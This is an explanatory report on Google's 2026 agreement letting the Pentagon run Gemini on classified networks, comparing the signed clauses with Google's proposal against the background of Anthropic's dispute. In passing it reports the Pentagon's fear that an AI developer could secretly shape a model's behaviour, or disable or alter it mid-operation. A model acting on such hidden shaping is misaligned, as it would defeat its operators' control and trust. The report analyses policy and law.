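# Google's negotiating position in the April 2026 Pentagon talks on classified use of Gemini

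## Background: Google's military work and the dispute over limits on AI

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement letting the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) run Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on classified networks. On 16 April, during the negotiations, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had proposed contract wording against using its models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Neither party appears to have published the full contract, so outsiders know its wording only through press reports. How much of Google's proposal survived, and whether the surviving wording obliges the department to do anything, are still in dispute.

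Gemini is a set of large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of data and produce text, computer code or analysis on request. With access to software tools, they can also carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, builds Gemini for general use, so the same model can summarize a meeting or an intelligence file. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who saw "huge risks" in this generality, since Google had not trained or evaluated the models specifically for surveillance or weapons.

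A classified network is a government computer system cleared for secret or top secret information. Military staff use these networks for tasks including mission planning and weapons targeting. Claude, Anthropic's rival model, reached classified networks before Gemini did, partly through Maven Smart System, a military platform that the contractor Palantir supplies. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets there for the US campaign in Iran. Jessica Tillipman teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, and much of the argument over Google's contract concerns that subject.

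### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs ordinary US government purchasing contracts. It supplies standard clauses and a standard process for settling disputes, so the parties to a FAR contract don't have to negotiate many of its terms. Some of these terms heavily favor the government. An agency can end the contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work without the supplier's agreement. The supplier gets protections in return, mainly through the Contract Disputes Act, but they work slowly. Tillipman explains that a contractor in a dispute with the government must typically keep performing the contract and pursue its claim afterwards, and that the remedy is usually money.

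A supplier can still limit what the government may do with a product. When an agency buys commercial software under Part 12 of the FAR, it starts from the terms other customers get, including the seller's acceptable use policy. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman observes that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. Whether a particular company can do so depends on how the agency is buying and what the two sides agree to.

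An other transaction agreement is a federal agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), often for research or a prototype. The parties negotiate most of its terms, so an agency can secure broad rights and a supplier can build in restrictions. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, though the parties may copy its procedures into their agreement. A right to terminate or a remedy for breach exists only if they include one. Precise wording also matters more, because no standard FAR clause fills the gap if a restriction leaves it unclear who must do what.

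### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

In 2018, Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage as part of finding targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. According to Nolan, management at first refused to back down but later let the contract lapse. Google also published a set of AI principles, in which it promised to stay out of AI weapons and out of any surveillance that broke international norms.

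In February 2025 the company revised the principles and removed that pledge from its public website. It needed no customer's consent because the pledge was only company policy. From then on, any limit on Gemini's use in weapons or surveillance had to come from the law, a contract, or safeguards in the models themselves. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made it harder for staff to organize by shutting down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

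On 14 July 2025, five months after the revision, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could spend up to $200 million on each award but did not promise to spend that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps itself, for a range of military missions. According to Washington Technology, the Pentagon made all four awards as other transaction agreements. Each company therefore had room to bargain for its own terms.

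On 9 December 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's whole workforce access to generative AI. The Pentagon chose the government edition of Gemini to run on it. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) puts that workforce at roughly three million civilian and military staff. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, so using Gemini on classified networks required a further agreement.

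### The "any lawful use" memo

A month later, on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo directing that any Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July. This language lets the Pentagon use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law permits, so suppliers must drop any limits stricter than the law. Google's April talks took place just over halfway through the 180 days.

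Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering not only contract terms but also the filters and trained refusals that a company builds into a model. On that reading, a supplier could accept the required clause and still fail to meet the instruction if its model refused a lawful request. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, has since proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases.

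The Pentagon defends the standard by arguing that the president and the officials under him should decide whether to carry out a lawful operation, and that a software company should have no say. Tillipman does not claim that companies should run operations. She objects that someone has to decide what "lawful" means during an operation, and that the Pentagon is "often the only interpreter in the moment". A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but it may not get an answer until months or years after the use it objected to.

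### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic faced the demand before Hegseth put it in a memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the two sides mostly do not contest the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those prohibitions were in force. In the fall of 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".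 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on surveillance and weapons in a long exchange of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the existing law, so a promise to obey the law gives less protection than it appears to. On weapons, he argued that Anthropic did not believe Claude could yet do the job reliably, and that mistakes would have grave consequences. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

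Michael saw the company's position as a claim to approve operations. In a later declaration he said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. An official planning for war might understandably hear it differently, because an exception that depends on a phone call to the supplier also lets the supplier refuse. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's "veto" again in its dealings with Google.

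At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

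On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, accepting the "any lawful use" standard and tying its limits on surveillance and weapons largely to existing law and policy.

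Congress had a different problem in mind when it created the supply chain risk label in 2010. It was concerned that globalized manufacturing had left military systems open to attack, and the statute Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as one of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for applying the label to Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as Anthropic pressed for terms stricter than the law and became hostile in the press. Yet Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had formally made the designation, when he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment that "we are very close here".

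### The two lawsuits

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged Hegseth's designations under two statutes in separate courts. In California, it contested the designation under § 3252 and the orders of 27 February. In Washington, it petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review a parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

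On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the actions before her but left the Pentagon free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. The judges considered the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war more serious than a limited financial harm to one company.

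News of Google's proposal broke eight days after that order. Google was asking for wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons while Anthropic, a competitor that had insisted on limits in the same two areas, remained under a Pentagon designation. Some Google and OpenAI employees had filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Tillipman had warned in Washington Technology that a penalty of this kind gives companies strong incentives to accept whatever terms the government demands, and Nolan notes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing. There is no public information on how much any of this influenced Google's negotiators. The designation could also have helped them a little, since the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems and needed replacements.

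On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued her final ruling, largely in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of § 3252. Lin emphasized that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. By then the government had largely dropped the suggestion of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic could not be trusted, because it might secretly shape a model's behavior before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model before use and had never explained why such testing would miss the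 problem.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit accepted the argument from trust and rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized under the contract. Deferring to this fear gives the Pentagon a good deal of room, because any company that trains its own model, including Google, could in principle do the same thing, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon set it apart.

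The California judgment did not protect Anthropic from the Washington ruling because the two concern different statutes. According to Huamani, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring Anthropic's products from defense work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

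## What was reported on 16 April 2026, and who sought the deal

Erin Woo of The Information broke the news of the talks on 16 April 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge of them. She relied on only one of them for the terms. That person said the parties were discussing a contract for all lawful uses of Google's AI, and that Google had proposed extra wording to stop the military using the AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, "including targeting", without an "appropriate" degree of human oversight and control.

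What the public learned that day about Google's demands came from one anonymous source. Woo's description of the source would fit someone at Google or the Pentagon. A Google employee might have wanted colleagues to know that the company was asking for limits, while an official might have wanted it known that Google accepted the general standard. Neither party confirmed the account. Kachwala (2026), in *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports*, wrote that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The source was probably well informed, though, because the sentence reporters later quoted from the signed contract closely resembles the one Woo described.

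Woo put only the word "appropriate" in quotation marks. The rest is paraphrase, so it is unclear whether Google asked for an absolute "shall not" or something weaker. Other outlets then changed the paraphrase when they repeated it. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026) describes Google as seeking limits on "fully autonomous weapons", a narrower category than Woo's. Keegan, in *Google ditches its objection to defense work, pitches Gemini to Pentagon*, left out human oversight, which made the request look like an outright ban. Kachwala omitted "including targeting", which extends the proposal from the weapon itself to the choice of target. Woo's sentence is therefore the place to start when comparing the signed contract with Google's request.

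Even that sentence is ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight may qualify only autonomous weapons or surveillance as well. DIGITIMES Asia's *Google reportedly in talks with Pentagon over classified use of Gemini* took it to cover both. If that is right, Google was prepared to allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight, and was asking for much less than most readers would have understood.

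### Exceptions to a standard Google had already accepted

According to DIGITIMES Asia, The Information also reported that the talks built on a November 2025 agreement that let the military use Google's models for all lawful purposes, but only in unclassified settings. Google thus accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard about two months before Hegseth's memo required it in new contracts.

Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, had already said much the same in public. In the 6 March episode of the All-In podcast, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), the hosts asked him whether the other AI companies had resisted any uses. He replied that the Pentagon had Google "for all lawful use cases" and was trying to move it to classified networks. In a published transcript, the first half of his sentence puts Google on "classified networks" already,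 but this is evidently a mishearing of "unclassified", since he then describes the move to classified networks as something the Pentagon was still trying to do.

The concession also affected the models' behavior. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to lift their guardrails for ordinary users in unclassified work with the Pentagon. But they may not have lifted all of them. Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 11 February that OpenAI had removed many of its usual restrictions, though some guardrails remained, and that Google and xAI had struck similar deals earlier.

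Google had a fair reason for treating classified work differently. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cites a source who said that people on the unclassified networks would be making PowerPoint slides and were "not going to be developing autonomous weapons". A company that agrees to all lawful uses there gives up little in practice, but it gives up a great deal if it agrees to the same terms on a network where staff plan missions and select targets.

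This was an awkward bargaining position, however, because the Pentagon could point out that Google had already agreed to let the law set the limits. To explain why it now wanted further limits, Google had to argue from what soldiers and analysts would do with Gemini, and the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic was that a supplier should not judge such things. Exceptions that covered only illegal conduct would also take nothing away from "all lawful uses", while any that covered lawful conduct would contradict it, and the contract would need to make clear which wording prevailed.

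Google did not have to accept "all lawful use" as its starting point. Anthropic had refused that standard, and at least one Google employee had drafted an alternative. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a 25-page framework he wrote as a research scientist there. Under the framework, Google would have rejected "all lawful use" as its own standard. If a customer insisted on the phrase, Google would have asked to see the legal memoranda showing why each intended use was lawful, and declined any use that did not meet its own rules. For weapons, the framework required appropriate human control "over each engagement", with a neutral auditor checking compliance.

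Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about the framework on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says they had not done so when Google signed. His account is one-sided and incomplete, because he resigned over the deal and leaves out most of his private conversations. Google's lawyers may have considered something equally strict and dropped it. But if his account is accurate, much stronger demands had reached senior policy staff at DeepMind before Woo's article appeared.

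Turner also recalls that throughout March senior managers assured him that the leadership would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Woo's source said Google was discussing such a deal, with exceptions. The managers may have meant a deal without exceptions, or may not have known how far the talks had gone.

### Chips, cloud capacity and security clearances

Much of the discussion concerned equipment. Gemini would reach classified networks through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of the company's cloud that can run on separate, secured hardware. Google Distributed Cloud had very little computing capacity on those networks. Tom's Hardware, summarizing Woo's reporting, wrote that the short-term plan was to add racks of GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that most of the industry uses. The talks also covered Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), which nobody had yet installed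 in a classified environment. Google trains and runs Gemini mostly on TPUs in its commercial cloud, so it would want them for anything larger than a pilot.

Michael had mentioned this obstacle in March, when he said on All-In that Google would "have to build out infrastructure because this stuff's complicated". The Pentagon could more or less switch Gemini on in its unclassified platform, but classified use required Google to commit equipment and engineers first. That gave Google some leverage before signing. The leverage probably shrinks afterwards, because Google would find it hard to move racks from a secure military facility back to its commercial customers, and so would have more to lose by walking away once they were installed.

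Press accounts differ on whether Google was already doing classified work. Keegan said that Google's services "have never been used in classified work". Tom's Hardware reported that Google Distributed Cloud already held two security accreditations, which on paper made Gemini available for secret and top secret data.

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Google Cloud (2025) said the edition of Gemini on GenAI.mil was authorized at that level. Level 6 covers information classified as secret. Google Distributed Cloud received Level 6 authorization in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and had a separate authorization for top secret data. Washington Technology's *Google is 'all in' on government business* (2025) reported at the time that Level 6 allowed the military to use Google's tools in classified environments.

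Accreditation permits a system to hold classified data, but it doesn't mean the Pentagon is using that system. Tom's Hardware noted that Amazon and Microsoft run substantial classified workloads and Google does not. In February, Axios reported that Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, so Gemini's clearance had not yet led to ordinary use. Keegan's "never" covers every Google service, a broader claim than any other outlet made. Google probably had permission for classified work but was doing little or none of it. The main issues left to settle in April were therefore how much hardware Google would install and on what terms the Pentagon could use it, rather than security approval.

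### What Google stood to gain

Keegan wrote that Google was "actively working" to get Gemini into classified settings, but the phrase comes from a summary of Woo's article, so it isn't independent evidence of who approached whom. An internal Google strategy document that Woo saw is more informative. In it, Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, aimed for about $6 billion in bookings (the value of contracts signed, whenever the money arrives) from 2025 through 2027. Tom's Hardware gives the defense share of that target as $2 billion.

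Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million allowed under Google's July 2025 award, that would be only a tenth of the defense target. Google had also lost a bid for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control program. DIGITIMES Asia cited market data showing that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had won virtually all of the US government's contracts with the largest cloud companies. Google had about 14 percent of the overall cloud market, half of Amazon's share, and was further behind in classified work. A classified Gemini contract could help it close that gap, because an agency that runs Google's model on Google's hardware has a reason to move other work to Google too.

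The sums were small for Alphabet. Spread over three years, $6 billion is $2 billion a year, about 0.5% of the more than $400 billion that DIGITIMES Asia reports as Google's 2025 revenue. The public sector division badly needed defense contracts to meet its plan, but the parent company could have refused this one without noticeably hurting its finances. A refusal might still have harmed it in Washington, as the treatment of Anthropic had shown.

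The clearest evidence that Google courted the Pentagon is a meeting on 26 February. Telecomlive's *As Anthropic clashed with Department of Defense*, which summarizes a New York Times report from March, states that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, met Michael that day to pitch the company as a defense partner, offering a reliable and expanded supply of AI tools. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms the same day, one day before Hegseth's deadline. Whether or not Kurian planned the timing, Google was offering reliability just as the Pentagon was losing confidence in its main supplier. The pitch gave Google an opening but also made it harder for the company to demand limits later, because by then the Pentagon regarded a supplier's limits as a sign of unreliability.

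However, Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew on 11 February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although the government had selected its submission to advance. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The company was evidently willing to give up money to avoid a weapons project. A contract for a general-purpose model is harder to screen in this way, because nobody has to specify a weapon in advance.

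### What the Pentagon wanted from Google

Kurian's meeting cannot have started the talks. On 10 February Michael told technology executives at a White House event that the military wanted their models on both unclassified and classified networks, according to Jeans and Seetharaman. On 15 February Axios reported that the Pentagon was already negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI about classified work. A senior official claimed that one of the three had agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic. By 19 February Axios described the negotiations as more urgent, because the Pentagon might have to replace Claude. The official was confident that Google and OpenAI would both accept the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work, but Axios's sources doubted it. Google declined to comment.

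Turner quotes press reports from that month describing Google as "close" to a classified deal on all-lawful-use terms. Yet according to Woo's source, the two sides were still discussing the wording in mid-April. The infrastructure, the exceptions and the Pentagon's own doubts about Google are all plausible causes of the delay of nearly two months.

After the US raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, Michael became alarmed that the military depended on a single AI supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was trying to get Google's AI into classified settings too. Michael wanted to offer all the companies "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". On 10 March he told Bloomberg that Gemini agents would begin on unclassified networks and "then we'll get to classified and top secret", and confirmed that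 talks with Google about the classified cloud were under way (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Google Deploys AI Agents to Help Pentagon Automate Jobs* quotes the end of his answer: "I have high confidence they're going to be a great partner on all networks."

Michael was negotiating in public when he made these remarks, and he had reasons to sound confident. If Anthropic believed that replacements were on their way, its threat to hold out would lose force. But he also slightly weakened his bargaining position with Google by showing that the Pentagon wanted Gemini and had only three serious options. On All-In, he said he would need at least two models at any given time, and that without Anthropic he expected to have three to choose from. He added that Google had a long-term advantage because it owns its cloud, whereas a company like Anthropic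 has to pay another firm's margin.

Nobody has published a record of the first approach. The evidence suggests that Google pursued the deal, but not that it talked a reluctant Pentagon into it. Google had obtained the security approvals by mid-2025, set itself a large defense sales target, and sent a senior executive to make its case. But Michael was asking for models on classified networks more than two weeks before Kurian's visit, and by March he was describing the effort to bring in Google as the Pentagon's own.

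Turner quotes a New York Times article of 18 March in which two people familiar with the discussions said that some at the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven. The court brief that Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, had signed in support of Anthropic added to the worry. A former official told the newspaper that some in the administration feared Google might back out again even after agreeing to broad use. Turner, who recruited Dean and several other signatories, thinks the brief helped to stall the negotiations. He has an interest in believing this, but the former official's account gives his view some support.

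This history could have helped or hurt Google in the talks. A company that has walked away once can credibly threaten to do it again, which gives it leverage. But the Pentagon was looking for suppliers that would not walk away. Every restriction Google requested risked reminding officials of 2018, so its negotiators had some reason to ask for mild wording.

Google was becoming both more useful to the Pentagon and easier to replace. In April, Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that military users had built thousands of AI agents with a Google tool within weeks, and a Pentagon official called the company "a great partner". On 1 May, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with Google and seven other companies, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI,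 NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these mainly supply chips or cloud services and could not have replaced Gemini, but OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, could have. If Michael meant what he said about identical terms, any real restriction he granted Google would also have been available to the other companies, which gave him a strong reason to grant only wording that restricted the Pentagon very little.

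## What the signed agreement kept from Google's proposal

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter urging Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. The organizers seem to have thought the terms were still open, since in a report that day on the news site SpaceWar they described the limits on surveillance and weapons as something Google "has proposed". Alex Turner, who signed the letter, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he learned of the deal from a Signal group chat at 11:45 p.m. and that Google never announced it internally.

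The Information broke the news on Tuesday 28 April and quoted parts of the contract, again relying on one unnamed person. Reuters could not verify the report at first, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. Some parts were confirmed within hours. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the two sides had reached an agreement, and a Google spokesperson said that the company had amended its contract to provide API access, which lets other software send requests to Gemini and receive answers. An official in the research and engineering office, which Emil Michael heads, confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

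The evidence is therefore strong for the deal and its general standard, but not for the clauses on surveillance, weapons, vetoes and safety settings, because no official from either party has confirmed their wording on the record.

The accounts also differ slightly in wording, which calls for some caution. The Information's source gave the permitted use as "any lawful government purpose". The people quoted in GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, an item in a digest of legal news, gave it as "any lawful governmental purpose", and a source for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed "all lawful use". These differences are unimportant in themselves, but they suggest that some of the quoted wording was paraphrased from memory. That matters more for the sentence on surveillance and weapons, because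 much of its meaning depends on one verb.

### Which contract Google amended

Reports disagree about which existing contract Google amended. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) says it was the $200 million contract, which must be the one awarded in July 2025. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, a spokesperson for Google Public Sector calls the deal an extension of a November agreement, presumably the one that gave the military Gemini for unclassified work. 9to5Google also ties the amendment to the unclassified deal. Reuters, citing the spokesperson's statement to The Information, mentions only "its existing contract".

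Both accounts could be true. In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described the July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and later amendments that widened the work. If Google's November agreement was one of those amendments, the classified deal changed the July award for at least a second time, and a spokesperson might have mentioned only the most recent version. This would fit with OpenAI's classified deployment, which is covered by an amended version, dated 27 February, of its July 2025 contract. The Intercept treats Google's deal as a follow-up of the same kind.

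The July award, which initially committed $1,999,998 of a possible $200 million, was certainly an other transaction agreement. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590013* (2025) lists it as one for a prototype and reproduces the Pentagon's notice of the award. An amendment does not ordinarily change the type of agreement it amends, so the classified deal is probably an other transaction agreement too. If the November agreement was instead a separate purchase, it could be an ordinary contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and nobody has published a document number that would rule this out.

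The Pentagon's notice estimated that Google would complete the work in July 2026, less than three months after the April signing, but HigherGov gives an end date of 14 July 2027. It would be strange to install racks of hardware in secure facilities under an agreement about to expire, so either the later date already applied or the parties extended the term when they amended the contract.

### The two texts compared

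The table below compares the proposal, as The Information described it on 16 April, with the signed text as reported in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* and in the earlier version of that story that The Jerusalem Post carried. Quotation marks in the middle column enclose words that The Information quoted from the proposal.

| | Proposal, as reported on 16 April | Signed text, as reported on 28 April |
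|---|---|---|
| General standard | all lawful uses | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | domestic mass surveillance | "domestic mass surveillance" |
| Weapons | autonomous weapons, including targeting | "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" |
| Qualifier | without "appropriate" human oversight and control | "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Verb | to prevent (the reporter's word) | "is not intended for, and should not be used for" |
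| Who takes the position | Google | "the parties agree" |
| Military decisions | not mentioned | Google gains no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
| Safety settings and filters | not mentioned | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

The signed agreement names the same uses as Google's proposal, in almost the same words. It says "target selection" where Erin Woo's paraphrase of the proposal in The Information said "targeting". "Target selection" appears narrower, since armed forces generally use "targeting" for a longer process that includes matching a weapon to the target and assessing the damage afterwards, but Google's draft may already have said "target selection". The qualifier about human oversight and the word order are also unchanged, so the agreement, like the April proposal, leaves open whether human oversight would make domestic mass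 surveillance acceptable too.

Google also got the Pentagon to agree to the sentence. This was not trivial, because the sentence was a joint statement naming both of the subjects Anthropic had raised, and a few months earlier the Pentagon had told Anthropic to remove every restriction. But the Pentagon probably conceded little, since, as Reuters noted, it had already said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The sentence, which this report will call the restricted-uses clause, put into a contract roughly what officials were telling the press.

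Woo's April article mentions neither of the clauses in the last two rows, but the Pentagon may have proposed them before the final eleven days. Her source was describing the language Google wanted, and these clauses look like things the Pentagon wanted. Michael had been complaining about suppliers' vetoes since his dispute with Anthropic, so the no-veto clause may have been in the Pentagon's draft for weeks before anyone leaked Google's. The safety-settings clause is less certain, because the press accounts only paraphrase it, and "help in adjusting" could describe anything from answering an engineer's questions to retraining a model that refuses too often.

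### Did Google ask for a ban?

The verb is the hardest part to compare. Woo wrote that Google had proposed language "to prevent" its AI from being used in these ways, which describes the language's purpose. That description could fairly apply to a draft that read "the Government shall not use" or to one that already read "should not". The signed agreement's "should not be used for" is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon got Google to accept weaker wording.

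Kachwala, for Reuters, and the organizers of the employees' letter repeated the verb, but neither adds independent evidence, because Kachwala was summarizing Woo and nothing suggests that the organizers had seen the draft. According to SpaceWar, employees called the proposed safeguards technically unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They would have had a simpler objection if they had known that the draft contained only a "should".

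If Google did ask for a prohibition and gave ground, the surviving text is what one would expect. Changing "shall" to "should" is about the easiest way for a lawyer to weaken a restriction. Google keeps the subject matter and the qualifier, and can still quote the sentence to worried employees, while the Pentagon escapes most or all of the obligation. Michael had good reason to insist on the edit after his break with Anthropic over the same two subjects. On this account, the close match between the two columns doesn't show that Google got what it wanted, because a negotiator who had won the change of verb could leave the rest alone.

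The same facts are also consistent with Google never having sought a ban. It had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work the previous November, and some officials already suspected that it would walk away again, as it had from Project Maven. A company in that position might well open with language the Pentagon could easily accept. Turner's account fits this explanation, since his own stricter contract language reached senior policy staff but, he says, was never evaluated. He describes the signed terms as "near the floor" of what he had imagined possible. He also infers from the lack of any binding provision that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, probably never threatened to resign over the deal. But the outcome doesn't show what Google's lawyers first proposed, and Turner also mentions one senior person who worked hard to stop the agreement.

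The Information's second article is a slight reason to think the draft was always mild. The Information reported both the proposal and the signed text, and a softening from "shall not" to "should not" in under two weeks would have been newsworthy. The outlets that summarized the article do not mention one. But The Information may never have had the draft's exact words, in which case it could not have noticed the change.

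The signed amendment, if published, would not settle whether Google gave ground, because it would show only the final text. Settling that would take the drafts that the two sides exchanged before 27 April, or an account from someone who handled them. Google gave ground if an early Google draft contained "shall not", "may not" or a right to suspend service, but not if its first version already used "should not". Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's negotiations comes from emails and declarations in a court record, and Google has brought no such case. Drafts occasionally become public in other ways. The Intercept received papers that included two in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI both responded that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

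### "Should not" in Google's own statements

Google responded to the news on 28 April with a statement that eWeek attributes to company spokesperson Jenn Crider. In the version printed in the Washington Examiner, Google says it is committed to a "private and public sector consensus" on what AI "should not be used for", naming domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry, with a qualifier about appropriate human oversight. This wording lacks the words "and control" and the parenthesis on target selection, but it otherwise nearly matches the restricted-uses clause, which lends some support to The Information's leaked text.

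Crider presented the limit as a shared opinion about AI and did not claim that the contract forbade anything. The omission is conspicuous because the statement was a reply to a protest by 600 employees, who would have welcomed a prohibition. In February, the day after signing its own deal, OpenAI had published a blog post insisting that its contract contained clauses prohibiting domestic surveillance. Google may have been more candid, or its contract may have given it less to cite. Either way, the statement is better evidence about the signed text than about the draft, because by 28 April a spokesperson could hardly describe the limits in stronger terms than the company had just accepted, whatever it had first asked for.

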